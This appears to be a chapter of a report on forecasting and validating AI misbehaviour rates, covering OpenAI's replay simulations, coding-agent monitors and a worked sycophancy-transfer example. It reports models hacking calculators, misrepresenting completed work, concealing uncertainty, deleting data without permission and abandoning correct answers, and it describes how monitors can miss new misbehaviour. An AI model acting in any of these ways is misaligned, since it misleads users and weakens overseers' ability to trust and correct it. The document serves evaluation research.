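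A high correlation between forecasts and outcomes is weak evidence that a simulation can predict change from one model to the next. In the published rates for 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the outcomes at 0.88, but GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with them at 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

The correlation would also be just as high if every forecast were a tenth as large, so it is not evidence that the absolute rates are right. A correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that the simulation can distinguish common problems from rare ones, which is useful when there is no earlier record to consult, but it doesn't show that the simulation can predict what a new model will change.

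### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, for instance in how its search tool works, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from earlier ones. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The replay used the same model and conversations as real use, so apart from chance, any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment.

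Suppose the forecast for some behaviour is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 60. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 2 (20/10) and the environment for a factor of 3 (60/20), so the forecast is too low by a factor of 6. The two errors can also offset each other. If the forecast had been 40, it would have been too high by a factor of 2 because of the change in conversations, and the full error would have been only a factor of 1.5.

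For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the system behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, much of the problem was an ordinary engineering fault. But all four models came from one series and served similar users. The conversations could become a much larger source of error for a product that people used differently.

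Rates of misbehaviour also changed while the same model was in use. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than between successive models, although the largest changes occurred between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. A forecast could therefore be accurate in a model's first month and wrong by its third. The researchers sampled old conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

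### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but an outside evaluator could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

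Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Rates on WildChat correlated with rates in real use at 0.65 across behaviours and models. To check whether WildChat data could be used to compare models, Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each behaviour separately. The average rank correlation with real use was 0.57. This figure is more informative for choosing a model, because differences between common and rare behaviours can't raise it.

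WildChat conversations were much worse at predicting behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work. Errors on six such behaviours were about 37 times larger than on the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so a model had few chances to mishandle a long task. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, although the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies in the old conversations would not have contained that behaviour.

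Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the grader used to identify deception. Without that reasoning, Sheahan and Carroll's average error on misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They then compared 15 models from four developers, using GPT-5.4 to judge which replies were misaligned. For 11 of the models, published scores from Petri, the tool for simulated tests described earlier, gave almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.97). This comparison doesn't test a forecast, because it includes no rates from real use of the other developers' models. Both methods may also be detecting ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misconduct that Petri is designed to find. Sheahan and Carroll add that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. The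 ranking barely changed with a different judge, but that was also an OpenAI model.

### Forecasts for coding agents

Replaying a coding session is harder than replaying a chat. A session can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and an unreleased model with access to the real systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses the tool simulator described in the previous section. Williams and colleagues tested this approach on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

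OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, uses this method to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. A monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often overall, but almost all the misbehaviour was minor, and both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases.

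The next comparison, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), found a larger difference. Sol, the strongest model in that family, took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, and monitoring of real use inside the company found increases of similar size. This is the best evidence so far that the method can anticipate serious misbehaviour by agents. The result was not entirely a forecast, though, because some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using an early version of Sol. OpenAI also warns that results from its own staff may not hold for customers.

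OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and reported about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with Sol. Both results come from simulations, so the comparison's value as a forecast depends on whether real use shows a similar drop.

### Later forecasts and outside checks

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts for ChatGPT but has had trouble checking them. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.5 card that the forecasts were sometimes significantly biased. In the GPT-5.6 card, published less than three months later, it said it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed the simulation too much. Improving a method can therefore prevent it from building up a track record. As of the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.4 was still the only release for which OpenAI had published a comparison between ChatGPT's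 real misbehaviour rates and forecasts frozen before anyone saw those rates.

The GPT-5.6 card predicts what will change by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, as Williams and colleagues had done to predict whether rates would rise or fall. If the simulation halves both models' rates, the ratio between them will still be right. The comparison doesn't correct an error that affects only one of the models.

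On this basis, the card predicts that Sol will produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies compared with 0.05%) and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed work. The card flags a change if a difference at least that large would occur by chance no more than one time in ten. It doesn't correct for the number of behaviours tested, so one or two of the flagged changes could easily be due to chance.

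The card also reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large for chance to explain. A developer can run this check before a release because it needs only the old model, but it would miss a problem that arises only with the new one.

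No independent group appears to have repeated the forecasts of rates, which would require private records from before and after a release. Outside researchers have, however, examined parts of the method. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether replaying a conversation removes traces of the original model. Judges rated how test-like conversations seemed, and their ratings differed between conversations with Claude and those with GPT or Gemini models. The gap remained after other models had rewritten the last nine messages, so the traces lie partly in the earlier messages. This may matter little when OpenAI uses one GPT-5 model to replay conversations from the previous one, but it could distort an outsider's comparison of several developers' models on the same old chats.

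*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested. It finds similar rates in both, except in tests where users try to get round the model's safeguards. This suggests that most of the tests did not look especially artificial to Beam. The comparison doesn't show whether Beam misbehaved equally often in both settings.

### What replayed conversations can miss

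OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including even one case, but the failure would happen about a hundred times in a billion real conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a serious failure is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Both publications recommend adversarial testing alongside the simulation.

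That correction wouldn't help with failures that depend on new abilities, because old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. If a new model can manage a company's servers, customers will start asking it to, but the conversations that OpenAI replays won't include any such requests.

New kinds of misbehaviour raise a similar problem for the audit. In retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking, the only new misbehaviour the researchers know of from that period, before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers conclude from this that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times in the sample. One success is not much evidence for that assumption. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes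 another OpenAI project, which looks for new types of failure after release by examining how users respond, on the grounds that some will inevitably appear only then.

The forecasts also depend on the grader's accuracy. Suppose a behaviour occurs five times per 100,000 replies, and the grader finds every case but also wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless replies. It will flag about 15 replies per 100,000, two thirds of them wrongly. Because the same grader assesses the simulated and the real replies, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly even though both are three times too high. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict how often its grader will flag a behaviour, and relies on separate checks to establish whether the grader is accurate.

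OpenAI has published some of those checks for the monitor it uses on coding sessions. It reports that the monitor caught 97.6% of cases from 21 real sessions that people had rated as level 3. The researchers then imitated a new kind of misbehaviour by removing the description of each type from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of its earlier level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. At the time, human reviewers mainly read sessions at level 3 or 4, so they might have missed a new type of misbehaviour. Graders that rely on a model's reasoning could also become less accurate as models change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gives monitors less usable information than Sol's did.

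Each simulated conversation also ends after one reply. In real use, a user might object to that reply, the model might give way, and the conversation might get steadily worse. The earlier messages in a replayed conversation come from the old model, so the test misses cases where the new model would have steered the user elsewhere. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in early experiments. But their outcome measure scored only one reply at a time, so it might not show the benefit of a simulation that captured a gradual decline.

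OpenAI designed the method, chose the behaviours, supplied the grader and holds the private data. Registering the forecasts and reporting the failed comparison make the results more credible, but outsiders still can't recalculate the real rates. The WildChat version partly solves this because anyone can replay those conversations. However, only a developer can check the forecasts against data from its own users.

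### Model-level tests and the monitoring of real use

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that testing a model can't by itself establish how a product built on it will behave. They write behaviour in use as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it (prompts, memory, tools and the user interface), and *C* is the setting, including the users, their tasks and any human oversight. Imagine two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes the doctor's question straight to the model. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products can differ greatly in safety, and no test of the model alone could reveal which is which.

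The researchers also tested three models with four sets of instructions, collecting 180 transcripts. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. Instructions designed to encourage this raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every set. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another. Each combination of model and instructions had only 15 transcripts, so the researchers could have missed smaller effects.

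The argument shows that *M* alone does not determine *B*, but tests of *M* could still help predict *B*, because a forecast can be useful without being certain. Vishwarupe and colleagues limit the argument to cases where *S* and *C* can vary. In OpenAI's study, the product and its users stayed roughly the same while the model changed. In categories where models failed at least one of the Challenging Prompts, even those prompts usually predicted the direction of a large change. Neither method was designed to predict what the same model would do in a clinic's software.

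Companies already measure their products directly, through usage data, experiments on users and operational statistics, and one objection is that researchers therefore don't need new tests of alignment in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that companies take these measurements, but reply that clicks, speed, repeat visits and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers or have to do most of the work of correcting its mistakes. They would prefer to standardise the existing measurements and extend them to cover these questions. None of the 16 benchmarks they reviewed scored whether an answer helped the user verify it.

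OpenAI's work weakens part of this reply, because the company measures not only commercial success but also deception and harmful content in real conversations. It has also extended misbehaviour monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. But OpenAI still decides which behaviours to count. One of its 20 categories is concealed uncertainty, which affects whether users know when to check an answer, but no category covers whether the answer gives them a way to check it.

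Monitoring can't replace a forecast, because it detects harm only once people are using the model, but it does provide the outcomes needed to check forecasts. OpenAI learned that it had underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold because it kept counting cases after release. A clinic that built its own product on the same model would need its own records to find a comparable error.

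## How to test whether a pattern transfers

A company can check whether a test result carries over to its own product with far less data than OpenAI used. For example, a hypothetical company that runs a study-help app is choosing between twelve models and worries that they will abandon correct answers when students dispute them. It can collect up to 6,000 test responses from each model.

### The claim and the criterion

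The company first has to say exactly what it wants to predict, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three separate benchmarks, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under rebuttal, how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas. The company is worried about the first behaviour, so it writes: "Models that give way less often in the test will also give way less often when students dispute a correct answer in the app."

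It limits this claim to English text chats and to questions that all twelve models answer correctly at first. Using only these questions ensures that every model faces the same disputes, but it leaves out hard questions, where models may abandon their answers more easily.

The criterion is a month-long trial with volunteers from ten courses. The app randomly assigns each conversation to one of the twelve models, so that no model gets the more stubborn students. Teachers read the conversations in which a student disputed a correct answer, without being told which model wrote the replies, and mark whether the model abandoned that answer. There are about 100 such disputes per model in each course. The company will use the ranking to choose a model, and the rate of abandoned answers to decide whether students need a warning.

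### Changes that should and should not matter

Next, the company lists the features of a conversation that could change the result. Earlier research suggests several. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which asking only "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting something. The subject, the answer format and the length of the conversation could matter too.

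For each feature, the company has to decide whether a change *should* affect the model's judgement. Two older methods test these cases separately. According to *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList tests whether a model fails when only the wording changes, while Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets test whether its answer changes when the meaning does.

A student's confidence or distress shouldn't change whether the model stands by a correct answer, although it may reasonably change the model's tone. A good model should also accept valid corrections, so the company adds a separate set of conversations in which the first answer is wrong and the student is right. Without them, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

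In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) put one social situation to a model in eight versions, for example with the user sounding confident, asking for reassurance or describing distress. Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions in which one reply is judged sycophantic and the other is not. If *k* of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score is *k*(8 − *k*)/28, which is 0.57 when half are sycophantic and zero when none or all are. A model that always flatters the user therefore counts as perfectly stable, so Huang and colleagues also report the rate of sycophancy under neutral wording. One of the eight versions also tells the model to judge independently. A model that obeys this instruction becomes less sycophantic but may get a worse sensitivity score, which is a reason to score the effect of the instruction separately from the effect of how the user presents the situation.

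Evaluators also have to check that a rewording preserves the meaning. Alsayed had a model write sets of three interview answers that were meant to differ only in style. In the final test, AI-assisted reviewers judged 46 of the 72 sets equivalent, 25 not equivalent and one uncertain.

### Thirty contexts from 6,000 responses

The company tests every combination of five subjects (physics, biology, history, law and grammar), three kinds of dispute (a bare doubt such as "are you sure?", a confident wrong claim and an appeal to a teacher) and two answer formats (multiple choice and free text). This gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 contexts. If every law question came with a confident wrong claim and every physics question with a bare doubt, the company couldn't tell whether the subject or the kind of dispute had made a model change its answer. Each subject has 200 questions, and each question appears once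 in each of the six combinations of dispute and format, so a difference between formats can't come from the questions.

In the earlier example, the variances were 25 for models, 100 for interaction and 400 for chance. With 6,000 responses, the remaining chance variance is 400/6,000 = 0.07 however the company divides them among contexts, so only the number of contexts affects the generalizability coefficient. One context would still give only 0.20, but thirty independent contexts with 200 responses each would give 25/(25 + 3.33 + 0.07) = 0.88.

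Using a hundred contexts would raise the coefficient to 0.96, but it would mean writing seventy more. Each context would also get only 60 responses, which would nearly double the standard error of its result, from 1.4 points to 2.6. Yes-or-no marks are noisier than the example assumes, with a chance variance of up to 2,500, but even at that maximum the coefficient for thirty contexts would be 0.87.

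In practice, the variances have to be estimated from a pilot. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in deployment. On MMLU, a plan based on a pilot spent the budget first on new questions and then on new wordings. A plan that made every call three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence from medical trials that pilots are usually too small to estimate precisely how similar results within a group are. A safer design would still work if the interaction variance were twice the pilot's estimate.

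### Why thirty paraphrases are not thirty contexts

Having a model paraphrase one physics dispute thirty times would probably add little information, though it would take much less work. All thirty versions would share the same subject, dispute and format, so a model that is unusually weak on one would probably be weak on the others. Suppose 90 of the 100 units of interaction variance are common to all the paraphrases and 10 depend on the wording. Averaging over thirty paraphrases leaves 90 + 10/30 = 90.3 units, and the coefficient is 0.22, barely higher than with a single wording.

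*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction to this problem. If prompts come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then *n* prompts carry as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, the thirty paraphrases count as 30/27.1, or about 1.1 contexts. More paraphrases would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same limit when models judged an answer repeatedly. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

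The damage from ignoring such groups varies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses but used the same 350 prompts throughout. By its own estimate, the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and its published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, although no main effect changed direction. In *JudgeSense* (2026), accounting for shared source documents changed no conclusion. An earlier version of that analysis guessed the groups from the items' names and missed the shared sources in two of the four tasks, so evaluators should record where each item came from. The simplest safe rule is to count a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as one unit, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does.

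The company's own thirty contexts have a milder version of this problem, because they reuse five subjects, three kinds of dispute and two formats. Suppose the interaction variance of 100 consists of 20 from subjects, 20 from disputes, 10 from formats and 50 from particular combinations. The variance left after averaging is then 20/5 + 20/3 + 10/2 + 50/30 = 17.3, and the coefficient is 0.59 instead of 0.88. The company could get closer to 0.88 by giving each context its own subject and kind of dispute, but it would then learn less about why a model gives way. The choice depends on whether it mainly wants an explanation or a good average.

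### Leaving out whole types of context

A common way to check a forecast is to split the data at random, build the forecast on one half and test it on the other. If the company did this with its 6,000 responses, both halves would contain all thirty contexts, and the models' averages in the two halves would correlate at more than 0.99. But the models' test averages would correlate at about 0.42 with their results in a single context of a new kind, assuming the same variances, even if the thirty contexts were independent.

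Splitting data randomly into training and test sets can be misleading. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) used solar cell data that often included several cells made to the same recipe, and a random split put some of these duplicates in the training set and others in the test set. The study compared published models with a lookup table that predicted each cell's efficiency from its duplicates. The table matched the best published accuracy, with an average error of 2.64 percentage points. When the researchers kept duplicates on the same side of the split, the table's error rose to 3.79 points, the same as predicting the median for every cell.

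The overstatement can't be corrected by subtracting a standard amount. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), where programs sorted purchases into categories, duplicates raised the measured accuracy of text-based models by 0.8 to 8.6 points, depending on the model and the data. Repeating the random split doesn't help either, because repetition "cannot repair a split performed at the wrong unit" (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026).

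The right unit to leave out depends on the claim. To test whether it can forecast behaviour in new subjects, the company leaves out every law conversation, predicts the models' results on law from the other four subjects, and then repeats this for each other subject. It does the same with each kind of dispute and each format. To test whether the method will work for a new developer's models, it has to leave out whole model families, as Gevers and Daelemans did with commonsense benchmarks. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) leaves out whole programming assignments and reports a random split only for comparison. The gap between the two results indicates how much the forecast depends on having seen similar cases.

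This check is needed even when contexts look similar. *JE-IRT* (2025) predicts models' answers from numerical representations of the questions. Its representations of MMLU questions were moderately similar to those of questions in the other benchmarks, but its prediction accuracy on MMLU dropped substantially when the researchers left MMLU out of training. A pattern may also fail to transfer within a single domain. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to predict different columns of the same data set and found that success on some columns gave little assurance of success on others.

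These exercises help the company prepare for the trial. The trial is the real check on whether the pattern transfers, because its ten courses cover subjects the test left out and its students dispute answers in their own ways.

### Freezing the forecast

Before the trial starts, the company records each model's forecast rate and exact version, the marking rules, the conversations it will exclude, the scores it will report and what would count as failure. Before collecting data on models' preferences, Hung recorded four predictions and the observation that would count against each. The records were in the project's own repository, which is weaker evidence than filing them with a third party.

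Freezing the predictions isn't enough if the forecaster can still influence the test. Alsayed froze 432 predictions before comparing them with the reference answers, but had written the final test scenarios after seeing the results of an earlier round. The company can avoid this by having someone who hasn't seen the test results choose the ten courses.

The outcome must also exclude the data used to make the forecast. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that some earlier studies predicted a benchmark average from a sample of the questions that made up that average. Such a forecast becomes perfect once the sample includes every question, whether or not it predicts anything else.

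### Scores and simple comparisons

Rankings, rates and probabilities need different scores. The company scores the ranking by the rank correlation between the models' test results and their trial results, and the rates by the average error in percentage points. If giving way were very rare, the ratio between each forecast and the actual rate would be more informative, because an error of one percentage point is small for a rate of 30% but very large for a rate of 0.1%.

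If the company wanted to warn students during risky conversations, it would need the probability that the model gives way in each conversation. These forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the model gives way and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. For example, if a model gives way 30% of the time, always forecasting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while always forecasting 10% or 50% gives 0.25.

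These scores mean little without a simple baseline for comparison. *Beyond Scores* (2026) predicted which questions on one mathematics benchmark a model would get right from its results on another, with an average AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. Its two simple baselines both scored 0.50, no better than guessing. A tougher baseline would be the share of other models that got each question right. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) predicted the scores of left-out models with an average error of 0.076, compared with 0.181 for predicting the mean, but a forecast from general capability might also have beaten the mean.

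The company includes three predictions for comparison: the same average rate for every model, a forecast based on each model's general capability score, and the rate at which the developer's previous model gave way in last year's trial. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Forecast | Rank correlation with the trial | Average error in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average test rate for every model | None | 7.4 points |
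| General capability | 0.41 | 6.9 points |
| Previous model's rate with students | 0.48 | 4.6 points |
| Thirty-context test | 0.69 | 5.8 points |

The test ranks the models best, but the previous models' records give better estimates of the rate. Real students may be more persistent than simulated ones, which would raise every model's rate and make the test's forecasts too low without affecting the ranking. The company should use the test to choose a model and estimate its rate mainly from last year's records. The correlation of 0.69 is also about as high as the company could expect. With ten courses, the trial's reliability is about 0.71, so the highest expected correlation is √(0.88 × 0.71) = 0.79, or less if the thirty contexts are not independent.

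Comparisons also have to cover the same cases. In Alsayed's final test, the simplest scoring method disagreed with the reference in 1.95% of its decisions and the most elaborate one in 3.80%. But the simplest method made a decision on only 71% of the answers, while the most elaborate one did so on 85%, so the simplest may have left out more of the difficult answers.

### Uncertainty over courses and models

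Suppose the company's preferred model gave way in 19% of about 1,000 disputes. If we treat the responses as independent, the 95% interval is 17% to 21%. But the model's rate differed between courses, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the standard error over ten courses is 15/√10 = 4.7 points. With so few courses, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, and the interval becomes 8% to 30%. This interval already includes chance variation between responses, which contributes to the differences between courses.

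For quantities without a simple formula, such as the gap between two rank correlations, the company can use a *bootstrap*. It draws ten courses at random from the ten, allowing repeats, then draws responses within each and recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* warns that intervals computed this way tend to be too narrow when there are few groups, and that language-model evaluations often have only two to ten.

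The company doesn't need to resample the courses if it will use the app only in those ten. Whether it needs to resample the models depends on which models its claim covers. Suppose the test's advantage over the previous models' records, 0.69 − 0.48 = 0.21, has an interval from 0.04 to 0.37 when the company resamples courses and responses. That is good evidence that the test helps it choose among these twelve models. If it also resamples the models, the interval might run from −0.20 to 0.60, so the company couldn't claim that the test will be better for next year's models. Results from a small sample of models can be very misleading. The low coefficient in *Safety Under Scaffolding* rose above 0.70 in 18.4% of resamples of its five models.

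### When there is no outcome to observe

Students also ask the app how good their essays are, and the company may have no correct mark to compare its answers with. *Validity Without Ground Truth* offers a partial solution from stated-preference economics, which studies how much people say they would pay for things that nobody sells. Economists check whether people's answers change with the factors that should affect them and not with other factors.

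In the study, researchers asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year. Support should fall as the tax rises, and a policy that delivers more should be worth at least as much as one that delivers less. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" in all 600 of its first-round votes, including at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000, so its answers were repeatable but did not change with the price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o usually passed the tests of scale, but in five of eight comparisons they valued clean water across a whole region less than clean water in only the local area within it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test that the researchers could score.

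Even so, these two models' valuations at an income of $75,000 were about four and six times the average human estimates. The form of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked directly for a maximum tax, letting the models reason first multiplied Haiku's figure by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

The company can build similar tests for essays. An essay's mark shouldn't rise when the student says "I wrote this" instead of "a classmate wrote this", and it should fall when the company removes the evidence for the main argument. The company can record both predictions in advance, as the researchers did before their second round. A model that fails either test is unsuitable for marking, but one that passes both could still give every essay too high a mark.

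### Matching models to work tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) address the harder problem of forecasting which parts of people's jobs suit which AI systems. They build on Zhou and colleagues' method of rating what each benchmark question demands. From 19,535 rated questions, they estimated six systems' levels on eight groups of capabilities, such as language, social cognition and planning. They also asked 410 employees to pick their five most important work activities and, for each one, divide 100 points among the five capabilities it needs most.

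A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability levels, weighted by the points assigned to each capability. The levels are on a logarithmic scale. If planning gets 60% of the weight and language 40%, a system at level 2 in planning and level 5 in language scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2.

Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known capabilities. It ranked pairs of them correctly by suitability about 90% of the time. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so the result shows only that the method works if those assumptions are right. The researchers have not compared the scores with results from real workplaces.

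The scores are comparative and don't give a probability of success, because the employees rated how important a capability is, not how much of it the work requires. Planning, for example, might get the same weight for arranging a lunch as for closing a factory. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

Such a pilot should compare the profiles' predictions with those of an overall capability score. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little, so an overall score might have picked the same system. The profiles would be more useful for activities where their rankings differ from the overall ranking. For example, GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the middle group for building rapport. An employer could record the predicted rankings for several such activities, then try the systems on real work and see whether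 the profile or the overall score came closer to the actual ranking.

### What to report

Readers need to know which features the evaluator never varied. Hung lists three that the study held fixed, including the deployment context. Readers also need to know what a percentage measures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published safety result of 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each. The 95% interval for the share of flagged prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, but users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the share of flagged responses from the published figures.

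For its preferred model, the company could write:

> In 6,000 simulated English text chats, the model abandoned a correct answer in 14% of disputes. The chats covered five subjects, three kinds of dispute and two answer formats. We forecast the same rate for students on ten courses in other subjects and observed 19% (95% interval 8% to 30%, allowing for differences between courses). Our forecasts for all twelve models were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average. We have not tested questions that the model finds hard, other languages, voice chats or later versions of the model.
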